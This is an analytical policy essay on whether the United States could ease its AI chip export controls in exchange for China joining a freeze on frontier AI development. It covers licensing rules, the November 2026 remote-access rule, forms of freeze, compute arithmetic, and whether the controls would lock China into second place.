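# Easing US chip export controls in exchange for a freeze on frontier AI

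## The chip controls and the proposals for a freeze

The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced chips for building and running artificial intelligence, the machines that make those chips and, more recently, computing power for rent. These restrictions are export controls, which are legal rules that ban sending listed goods, technology or services abroad or require a licence to do so. They have been Washington's main tool for slowing Chinese AI since 2022. Over much the same period, researchers, campaigners and eventually the heads of some AI companies have called for a freeze, meaning an agreed halt to, or ceiling on, the development of more capable frontier models (the few strongest AI systems at any given time). A freeze would probably not last if only one of the two leading countries observed it, which has led to the idea of a bargain in which Washington eases its controls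 and Beijing joins a freeze in return.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It keeps a list of controlled goods, with technical thresholds, and a second list, the Entity List, of foreign companies and institutions that need special permission to receive American goods. A firm that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese customer applies to the bureau for a licence. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application, and the bureau then grants it, refuses it or attaches conditions. The bureau nearly always refuses applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial", while decisions under case-by-case review depend on the buyer and the use. The government can therefore loosen or tighten the trade considerably by changing the standard of review, without changing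 the list of goods.

American export controls also apply to goods that never enter the United States. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has them made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to items that foreign factories make with American technology or software, which includes nearly every advanced chip. For years the rules had a large gap, because they covered chips that crossed a border but mostly did not stop Chinese firms from renting the same chips over the internet in someone else's data centre. The Commerce Department acted against this practice, known as remote access, on 16 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

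Chips are a natural point of control because AI needs so many of them. To train a language model, a company runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, after each batch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Meta reported that Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of that period, can in practice sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second on such work. At that rate, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to train the model, while 16,384 of them, the most Meta used at once, would need a little over two months.

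Running a model of this size also takes a lot of processing, around 800 billion operations for every token it produces. A company with millions of customers, or with AI agents that work for hours on a task, needs that processing continuously. The processing power available for training and running models is called compute, and a country short of it has to train smaller models, wait longer for them, or serve fewer people.

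The thresholds in the rules follow from this arithmetic. Since 2023 the bureau has scored chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the main threshold of 4,800. A second test considers the chip's area, so that sellers cannot avoid the rule by dividing a powerful processor into several smaller ones.

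The Biden administration built most of the controls in a little over two years. In October 2022 it required licences for the best AI chips, and for the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make their own. The rule at first covered only chips that both processed data quickly and had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for the Chinese market with slower links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of link speed, which brought those versions under the rule. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other main makers of chipmaking machines, tightened their own controls the same year. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, along with more equipment and 140 new names on the Entity List. In January 2025 it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have extended licensing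 to most of the world and set allowances by country. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

The US has since both loosened and tightened its controls. As of November 2026, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier product, according to remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent carried by AsiaOne.

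### What a freeze could mean

People who call for a freeze want to freeze different things, and the differences matter a good deal once chips are part of the bargain.

The simplest form of freeze is a halt to frontier training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. No leading laboratory announced a pause. A halt is also hard to define, because companies now get much of a model's improvement from further training after the first large run, and an agreement that stopped only new large runs would let that work continue.

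A freeze could define "frontier" with a number by capping the compute used in any training run. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about superhuman AI, drafted a treaty that does this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, well under a tenth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and require countries to keep all but small clusters of chips in monitored facilities. Companies could not repeat some runs they completed years ago. The limit is low because algorithms keep improving. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. A cap set at today's frontier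 would therefore allow steadily better models. To hold capability still, a cap would have to start far below the present level or keep falling. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms for the same reason.

Another option is to cap the total compute that each country or company may own or operate. This would limit how many experiments a laboratory could run and how many copies of a model it could deploy, as well as the size of its largest training run. Few published plans go this far. The closest is probably *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, which proposes limits of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it, the latter equal to the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. But these limits apply to each AI system separately, so a country could still build many systems within them.

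Pacing, the mildest of the four, would slow development without stopping it. It also had the most prominent backing in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called in September for an American and Chinese "speed limit", and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the US government to help arrange a coordinated slowdown. Along with his call, Amodei restated his view that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China, so the best-known advocate of pacing opposes the concession this bargain would offer.

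The effect of chip sales would depend on the kind of freeze. Under a cap on total compute, every chip sold to China would use up part of China's allowance, so relief would not help a country already at its limit. Under a ceiling on training runs, more chips would let Chinese companies serve more customers and run more experiments, but not train a larger model, at least while everyone kept to the ceiling. Pacing gives the least protection, because the trailing side could use new chips to catch up while both sides were still moving. An American negotiator who might accept chips for a freeze under a strict ceiling could therefore sensibly refuse the trade under pacing.

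### Where the talks stand

Both governments rejected a slowdown in September 2026. On 14 September, President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington ten days later. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI. Forlini treated both remarks as refusals, which is fair, although Guo was responding to a public debate in the United States rather than a draft agreement. Some Chinese observers saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that any agreement was a long way off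 because the two countries had not even settled which models to test and how.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In the list of outcomes in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, AI is seventh of eight. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology.

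American officials have worked to keep the dialogue's remit narrow. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quoted Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as warning that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described an agenda covering methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The subjects he named did not include a limit on training or on compute.

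Even the incident channel is mostly an outline. As late as 17 November, neither government had explained who would staff it, which incidents would call for a warning, or what should happen after one, and they had announced no separate date for the November exchange, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A freeze would need both governments to agree on what counts as a violation, detect one, and know what happens next. They have not yet done the equivalent for accidents, where their interests conflict much less.

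Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a regional economic summit. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The firmest reported result was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which Bessent described to an interviewer the next day. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), includes a general line about keeping AI under human control but no commitment on military operations.

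Neither government has publicly offered to tie chip relief to a freeze. China's list of the September outcomes and its account of the Shenzhen meeting mention neither chips nor a freeze. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American version of the September agreement, which also consists of the dialogue and the channel. A private offer is possible, but the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, which suggests otherwise.

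Washington has, however, already relaxed one export control in exchange for something it wanted. The September list extends the results of trade talks in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. After those talks, Washington suspended for a year a rule that widened the Entity List to cover subsidiaries, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers depend on. Washington wanted minerals, which Beijing could supply without giving up any of its own ambitions in AI.

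The chips-for-freeze bargain therefore has no official sponsor, and it raises three questions. Could the trade be made, given what Beijing wants and what each side could verify? How much of its lead over China would the United States lose? And do the controls lock in that lead, so that a freeze with the controls still in place would keep China in second place? The last question affects the first, because a government that expects a freeze to make its disadvantage permanent has little reason to join without getting something in return.

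## What could be eased, and how the options differ

Relief means any easing of the US controls, from a promise not to tighten them further to full repeal. A concession is relief that Washington gives in return for something from the other side, such as joining a freeze. Each side's risk depends on what Washington offers. If relief takes years to arrive, Washington may change its mind before China benefits. Relief that nobody can undo could let China take the goods and then leave the freeze.

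The table sorts the options for easing controls by the product each one covers. The times are rough estimates based on how companies make and install each product, assuming Chinese buyers want it.

| What Washington eases | How soon Chinese compute grows | Whether Washington can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier chips | Months, as sellers deliver and data centres install them | Only chips not yet delivered |
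| Older chips | Months, or weeks where sellers hold stock | Only chips not yet delivered |
| High-bandwidth memory | Several months, if Chinese firms have processors to pair it with | Only memory not yet delivered |
| Chipmaking equipment | A year or more | Hardly, though a lack of parts and servicing would wear the machines down |
| Remote access | Days or weeks, where a data centre has chips free | Yes, but the renter keeps any model it has trained |
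| Entity List removals | Depends on the firm and on which other rules still bind it | Yes, but the firm keeps what it has bought |

### Chips, memory and machines

Near-frontier chips are Nvidia's Blackwell generation and later, which Chinese buyers cannot get even with a licence. Older chips are those up to the H200, which they can buy with a licence. By the Commerce Department's measure, total processing performance, the B200 (a Blackwell chip) scores about 36,000, the H200 about 15,800, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, about 2,400. One B200 therefore has the processing performance of more than two H200s, or of fifteen H20s. A buyer can make up for much of this difference by using more chips, but that takes more electricity and wiring. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) points out that many of the world's largest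 AI supercomputers still use H200s. An offer of older chips could therefore be very large, depending on how many Washington allowed.

Washington can revoke a licence and stop the next shipment, but chips already in Chinese data centres will keep working for several years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think it likely that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that reached China before the rules tightened in 2023. Nvidia could refuse repairs and software updates for chips already delivered, but this would do little more than inconvenience their owners.

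Easing the controls on high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment would help China make its own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Memory would help sooner, but only if Chinese factories had enough processors to use it with. It can also be stored for later use. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note, observed that Washington's slowness to close gaps in its rules had given China time to stockpile memory. If a supplier stopped deliveries after a breach of the freeze, the stockpile might take a long time to run down.

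Equipment takes longest to produce any compute, because a factory must install and tune the machines, then run silicon through hundreds of steps before it has a finished chip. However, a sale of 100,000 chips would add to China's supply only once, while machines that raised Chinese output by 100,000 chips a year would add half a million over five years, and China would still have the machines. Washington would keep some control, since SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has relied on the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron to service its machinery. But to cut off that servicing, Washington would need the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate or would have to apply its own extraterritorial rules, and the machines would decline slowly.

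Equipment is also what Washington seems least willing to give up. Rhodium Group separates "foundational" controls, meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking permanently, from "transactional" ones, which Washington imposes to have something to bargain with. The controls on chip-design software that the Trump administration imposed and then withdrew in 2025 were transactional. Rhodium classed the equipment controls as foundational and expected the administration to keep them even while it allowed more chip exports. It noted that Nvidia also had a reason to want the equipment controls kept, because weakening Chinese factories weakens Huawei.

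The value of removing a firm from the Entity List depends on what the firm does. An AI developer removed from the list still could not buy a B200, because the chip rules apply to every buyer in China. For a chip factory, removal could give access to machines and spare parts, and would then have much the same effect as easing equipment controls. Washington can legally put a firm back on the list at short notice, but in practice a listing can take months. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, along with six other firms in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, reported that the department had stalled the Megaspeed listing for months although Bessent and others were pressing for it. Relisting a firm that broke a freeze would face the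 same kind of delay.

### Rented compute and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, the United States hardly restricted remote access, so it could not have offered China easier remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling processing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

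The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It applies to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who ships advanced chips to such a data centre, knowing how it will use them, now needs a licence. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will review applications case by case.

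A volume is significant if the chips in use add up to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the equivalent of about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A laboratory that stayed within this limit would need roughly four years to repeat Meta's training run for Llama 3.1. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count covers data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work between buildings. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and videos for viewers, on the ground that they do not pose the same security threat.

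Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up with someone else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A third part requires foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

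Washington could offer to ease any of these provisions. It could grant licences to particular data centres without changing the rule. It could also raise the threshold or exempt more uses, which would be easy to do while the rule is interim and open to public comment, until 19 January 2027. Dropping the licence requirement for the five countries would first benefit their governments and data centre owners. Chinese tenants would benefit only if Washington also eased the restriction on serving them.

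Beijing may not see removing the rule as generous. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) quotes Guo, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, as saying that the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". Removing it would give Chinese firms real compute, but would only put them back where they were on 15 November. A negotiator in Beijing could fairly say that Washington was returning something it had just taken.

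Rented compute appeals to Washington because the chips stay with the operator, who can end a customer's access in minutes. The market has also reacted quickly to the rule. By 4 December, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). These are reports of intentions, two weeks into a 90-day period, and it is too early to say how much compute Chinese firms have lost. A drawback is that once operators have sold their chips and lenders have gone elsewhere, lifting the rule alone would not restore the lost capacity, so this form of relief will become slower the longer the restriction lasts.

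Chinese firms can still rent capacity in data centres inside the United States, which is a large gap in the controls. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. One of Rhodium Group's two scenarios for US policy would make such access deliberate, with Washington routing Chinese demand for American compute through the big US cloud companies. Of the options for easing controls, this would be the easiest to reverse. The chips would stay under US jurisdiction, and the cloud companies would know who their customers were.

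Even so, a laboratory that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished parameters home and run them on whatever hardware it has, even after its access is cut off. Under a freeze, Washington would therefore have to notice a forbidden training run in time to stop it before the laboratory had the finished model.

### Sales, standstills and promises

Washington has eased chip controls and traded export restrictions with Beijing before, but none of those episodes quite matches this proposal, in which China would accept a limit on its own AI development.

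The US eased controls on the H20 and H200 in exchange for money from Nvidia. Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to stay below the US export thresholds. The chip has little raw processing power but fast memory, so it is poor for training large models but good for running them. On 9 April 2025 the Commerce Department informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In July the White House assured the company that licences would come, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. Rules issued in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States, which Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate could mean as many as 2 million chips. In both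 cases the terms required payment from Nvidia but nothing from China, so Washington could not have accused China of breaking them.

In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave another account of the H20 when he suggested that Washington had released the chip to get Chinese rare-earth magnets. A few weeks earlier, Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Rhodium Group, which compared the two statements, also noted that officials didn't describe the H20 ban as a bargaining chip until they were giving it up. Lutnick's account therefore looks like an after-the-fact explanation, though it could still be true. If it is, the H20's release is the closest thing on record to a concession on AI chips, although Washington would still have been lifting a three-month-old restriction in exchange for minerals.

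The October 2025 exchange over subsidiaries and rare earths, which followed Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, was a mutual standstill. On 30 September, Washington had published the affiliates rule, which covered any company at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. China had announced its rare-earth controls nine days later. The exchange fits the definition of a concession, since Washington eased a rule and got something for it. But both sides gave up only what they had added in the previous few weeks, and Chinese firms had no better access to American chips afterwards than they'd had that summer.

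The standstill is now being extended only for short periods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends the affiliates rule only until 10 January 2027. China announced on 9 November that it would extend its pauses on extra tariffs, port fees and export controls against 16 American entities for two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026). Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that a further pause, on some Chinese controls over goods with both civilian and military uses, runs to 27 January. These short terms make it easy for either government to walk away. A company planning a data centre, or a government deciding whether to halt its best laboratories, could not rely on a permission that might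 lapse in eight weeks.

A promise not to tighten offers even less. The trade truce reportedly rests on such a promise, which Stan describes in the article on China's response as an unwritten understanding that Washington will hold off on new technology restrictions while China keeps critical minerals flowing. The promise gives China no additional chips and only spares it a loss, so its value depends on how likely that loss was. The November rule arrived while this understanding was supposedly in force, which will not have made Beijing willing to concede more for another promise. Even if Washington kept such a promise for years, the controls could still become more restrictive in practice because of how their thresholds work.

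### Fixed and sliding thresholds

A fixed threshold stays the same until someone changes it, like the score of 4,800 above which a chip has needed a licence since 2023. As American chips improve, the best chip that China may freely buy falls further behind the best available. The Biden administration wanted this gap to widen. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2022 that the United States would seek "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The administration also lowered the threshold over time. Rhodium Group calls the approach "freeze-in-place", which is unrelated to a freeze on AI models.

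A sliding threshold rises as chips improve. The Trump administration has reportedly planned to sell China chips that are "about 18 months behind the state of the art". If the speed of the best chip doubles every two years, a chip 18 months behind will always have about 60% of the speed of the newest one. A fixed limit set at that speed today would allow chips with about 60% of the newest chip's speed now, 30% in two years and 15% in four.

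Washington could also tie the sliding limit to Chinese chips, allowing sales only of products no better than what China can make in quantity. Phillips-Robins and Tan, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommend this. By their comparison, the H200 fails the test, with about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. They would also cap the number of chips sold, to hold total American compute at eight or nine times China's. They estimate that the ratio is now between 9 and 12 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants exports to stop whenever the ratio drops below 10 to 1. Any such rule requires a good count of China's chips, which nobody has. For 2025 alone, the administration put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated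 about 800,000.

A sliding threshold would offer relief in compute, since Chinese firms would get faster chips every year, and more than a fixed threshold would give them. It would not help them catch up, because the rule sets how far behind they stay. A government concerned mainly with serving its own economy might gladly accept the offer, while one worried about permanently being second would see little in it. Moolenaar's version offers barely any relief even in compute, because its floor of 10 to 1 is within the range of the current ratio.

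If the threshold were tied to Chinese chips, the American limit would rise whenever Huawei improved. Beijing could then get easier rules by spending more on Huawei, as Rhodium Group pointed out in 2025, and would not need to promise anything about frontier models in return.

A sliding threshold could still serve as a concession if each increase depended on China's conduct. The existing rules would allow that, because people have so far only talked about a sliding threshold, and no rule raises the limits automatically. The January 2026 rule for the H200 sets fixed limits, a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and US officials would have to decide to raise them. But the administration has wanted to raise them anyway, to keep Chinese developers on American chips and customers away from Huawei. Beijing has no reason to offer anything in return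 for an increase that it expects Nvidia to secure.

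## Whether the controls would lock China into second place

Lock-in means keeping the trailing country behind by closing off its ways of catching up. A country can trail for years without being locked in if it can still obtain more chips, find better algorithms or learn from the leader's models. One way to learn from them is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude and GPT aggressively. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

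A freeze and the export controls could each lock China into second place. A freeze on training stops both countries from making better models, so whichever has the best model on the first day keeps its lead, however many chips the other owns. The controls affect the compute gap, the ratio of compute available to American firms to compute available to Chinese firms. They would help keep that gap wide during the freeze and leave China short of chips when it ended. Easing them could narrow the gap, but it would not change the ranking of models, which the freeze would have fixed.

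### The argument for relief

The case for making relief a condition of any deal rests on four premises:

1. A country's position during and after a freeze depends on its compute.
2. The controls keep Chinese compute below American compute.
3. A freeze with the controls in place would therefore keep China behind.
4. Beijing will not sign a deal that keeps China behind.

If all four are true, Washington has to choose between the freeze and the controls.

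Supporters of the controls emphasize compute. In its two scenarios for the American and Chinese positions in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

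The best evidence that the controls would not lock China into second place is how well Chinese developers have done with about a tenth of the American compute. The state-run Global Times, in an article that the Russian outlet Sputnik republished as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), cited a Stanford University report that put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, described an industry that is working around its shortage of compute through hardware, open models and data. A broader objection is that a lead in models may not count for much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asked how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and engineering talent should matter less.

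However, following a leader takes less compute than leading, because a follower can read published methods, distil the leader's models and skip the experiments that failed. Public rankings also leave out models that companies have built but not released. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts that such models were behind several of the security incidents that preceded the September calls for a slowdown. AI is also taking over more of the work of building AI, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives as the main reason that progress has sped up since the summer. This makes compute more important, because a country that can run more copies of its models can do more research. Compute is therefore a poor guide to which country has the better model today, but a much better guide to what each could do during a freeze and how fast it could move afterwards.

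The controls are only partly responsible for limiting Chinese compute, because Beijing limits it too. According to Brookings, Chinese companies had bought no H200s by mid-May 2026 because their own government objected. Anthropic credits the American lead in compute to innovation by American and allied companies as well as to the controls, so some of the gap would remain without them. China also gets advanced compute despite the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

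Even so, Beijing has been turning away Nvidia's second-tier chip, whereas the controls deny China the best chips and the memory and machines it needs to make its own. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that China did not plan to make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 for two years, and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. The speaker also called the H200 six times better than the best chip available to China. That figure fits a comparison with Nvidia's H20, but Huawei's 910C is much closer to the H200. Beijing could also change its mind about imports, because China's leading AI firms want American compute for work that domestic chips cannot yet do well, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. A weaker version of the premise therefore holds, in which the controls are one of several causes of the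 compute gap and easing them would narrow it without closing it.

Many American opponents of a slowdown expect it to help China catch up. Leavy (2026) makes this charge in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. He is clearly right if only American companies stop, but a mutual freeze would stop Chinese companies too. A better objection is that any freeze gives Chinese chip factories time. Huawei could raise its output every year while the best American models stood still, and the controls would gradually lose their effect. The extra chips would help China only if the agreement let it use them, so whether a freeze favours the United States or China depends on the terms.

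The last premise, which Goldstein and Salib hold, is that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. This is a forecast, because Beijing has not received an offer. Mark Beall, who advocates a deal, describes a meeting in Beijing in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. When he mentioned the nuclear coordination that the United States and the Soviet Union had built up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union". One remark proves little, but it suggests that at least some people in Beijing associate arms control with being on the losing side.

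But if China refused a deal, it would still be racing a country with far more compute, and the controls would still be in place. If Chinese leaders expected to fall further behind, they might prefer to stop the race now. Governments have accepted inferior positions for similar reasons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, which could have outbuilt it. But Japan left the treaty system in 1936, when its leaders no longer thought the terms served them. Chinese commentators mostly say the gap is closing, and if the Chinese government believes them, it has good reason to keep racing. The premise is therefore probably true for now, but it would be less likely to be true if American models pulled clearly ahead.

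Even if Beijing would refuse a freeze that locked China into second place, easing chip controls might not be the only way to get it to agree. Washington could offer China a larger allowance under a compute cap or access to American models, or it could threaten an outcome worse than second place.

### Four forms of freeze

The table shows how each source of lock-in would work under four possible agreements.

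| Form of freeze | Would the freeze alone keep China behind? | Would the controls keep China behind? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling on training runs | Only if both keep existing models and the ceiling is too low to match the best American ones | Not in the size of new models, but in experiments and in use |
| Training halt with unrestricted use | Yes, in the quality of models | Yes, in the number of copies it can run |
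| Two-year pause | Only until the pause ends | Yes, especially once training resumes |
| Cap on total compute | Only if the United States gets the larger cap | Only until China reaches its cap |

Suppose the freeze set the same ceiling on training runs for both countries, at the 10^27 operations that Aguirre proposed. At the speed given earlier for an H100, a run of that size would take about 320,000 chips three months. That cluster would be very large, but China could probably assemble it if its government pooled chips from several companies. A three-month run at the ceiling of 10^24 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would take about 320 chips, which a university could afford. Once Chinese laboratories can reach the ceiling, the controls no longer limit the size of their training runs. American laboratories could still use their spare compute to run more experiments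 and get more out of each permitted run, unless the treaty also restricted research.

A low ceiling would also lock in the American lead if each country kept the models it already had. American companies trained their best models with far more than 10^24 operations, and China could not legally train a model to match them, even with extra chips. To avoid this, the negotiators could set the ceiling high enough for China to catch up, or require both sides to retire models above it. American laboratories would object strongly to retirement because they would lose their best products.

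**A training halt with unrestricted use.** A halt would immediately freeze the quality of each country's models. It would also end distillation, which involves training one model on the outputs of another. But each country could run as many copies of its models as its chips allowed. By the figures given earlier, an H100 could produce at most 500 tokens a second from a model the size of Llama 3.1. If an AI agent used 100 tokens a second, a country with a million such chips could run up to 5 million agents at once, and a country with 100,000 chips could run up to 500,000. In practice, memory limits would lower both numbers, but the ratio would stay at about ten to one.

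A freeze with the controls still in place would lock in two American advantages. The United States would have better models and could run ten times as many copies of them, which it could put to work on chip design, weapons, medicine or research into better algorithms. Easing the controls would let China run more copies but would not improve its models. An American negotiator might accept this concession, because the extra chips would increase China's economic output without giving it a stronger model, at least while the freeze held. Beijing would gain computing power under these terms, but its models would remain permanently second-best.

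If both countries stop training for two years and then resume with the chips they have, the pause fixes the ranking of their models only while it lasts. The compute gap at the end matters more, and it depends on what each country builds in the meantime. Suppose the United States starts with ten times China's compute. If American compute doubles each year while Chinese compute grows by 50%, the ratio rises to almost 18. If the growth rates are swapped, it falls to between 5 and 6.

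These ratios would make a large difference once training resumed. A run that would occupy all American compute for three months would occupy all of China's for about four and a half years at the higher ratio, and about a year and a half at the lower one. No country would put all its chips into a single run, and China's government could concentrate its chips more than Washington could, so the real difference might be smaller. Better algorithms would help both sides. If they kept improving at the rate given earlier, training a model as good as today's best would take an eighth of the compute by the end of the pause. China could then match today's frontier fairly cheaply, but the United States could use the same algorithms to go well beyond it.

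The argument for relief is most convincing if the pause is temporary, because the controls could decide who wins the race afterward. Relief would also be most dangerous for the United States in that case, since China could use every chip delivered during the pause as soon as it ended. A fixed end date gives both governments a reason to stockpile.

Under an equal cap on total compute, the United States would have to switch off chips or stop adding them while China built up to the same level. The controls would slow China's progress toward the cap and become largely redundant once China reached it. They could still determine whether China filled its allowance with efficient American chips or with Chinese chips that use more electricity for the same work.

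Washington would be unlikely to accept an equal cap, because that would mean giving up most of the American advantage. If negotiators instead set the caps in proportion to what each country had, at ten to one for example, the treaty itself would lock China into second place, and easing the export controls would be almost worthless to it. The two governments would then bargain mainly over the size of the allowances. Chip sales would matter only if China's allowance were well above what it could fill on its own.

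Not every deal therefore needs to include relief from the export controls. Relief would matter most under a pause with an end date, and would also matter considerably under a halt that leaves use unrestricted. Under a ceiling that China can already reach, Beijing could catch up in model size without relief. Relief could not fix the inequality created by a proportional cap, or by a low ceiling that exempts existing models. A Chinese negotiator worried about being second would do better to argue about the ceiling, the allowances and the treatment of existing models.

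### Controls as protection against breakout

Supporters of the controls reply that the compute gap would make a freeze safer. A country could break out of a freeze by leaving it, or secretly violating it, and racing ahead with the resources it already has. The fewer chips China has, the longer a breakout would take and the more time the United States would have to notice and respond.
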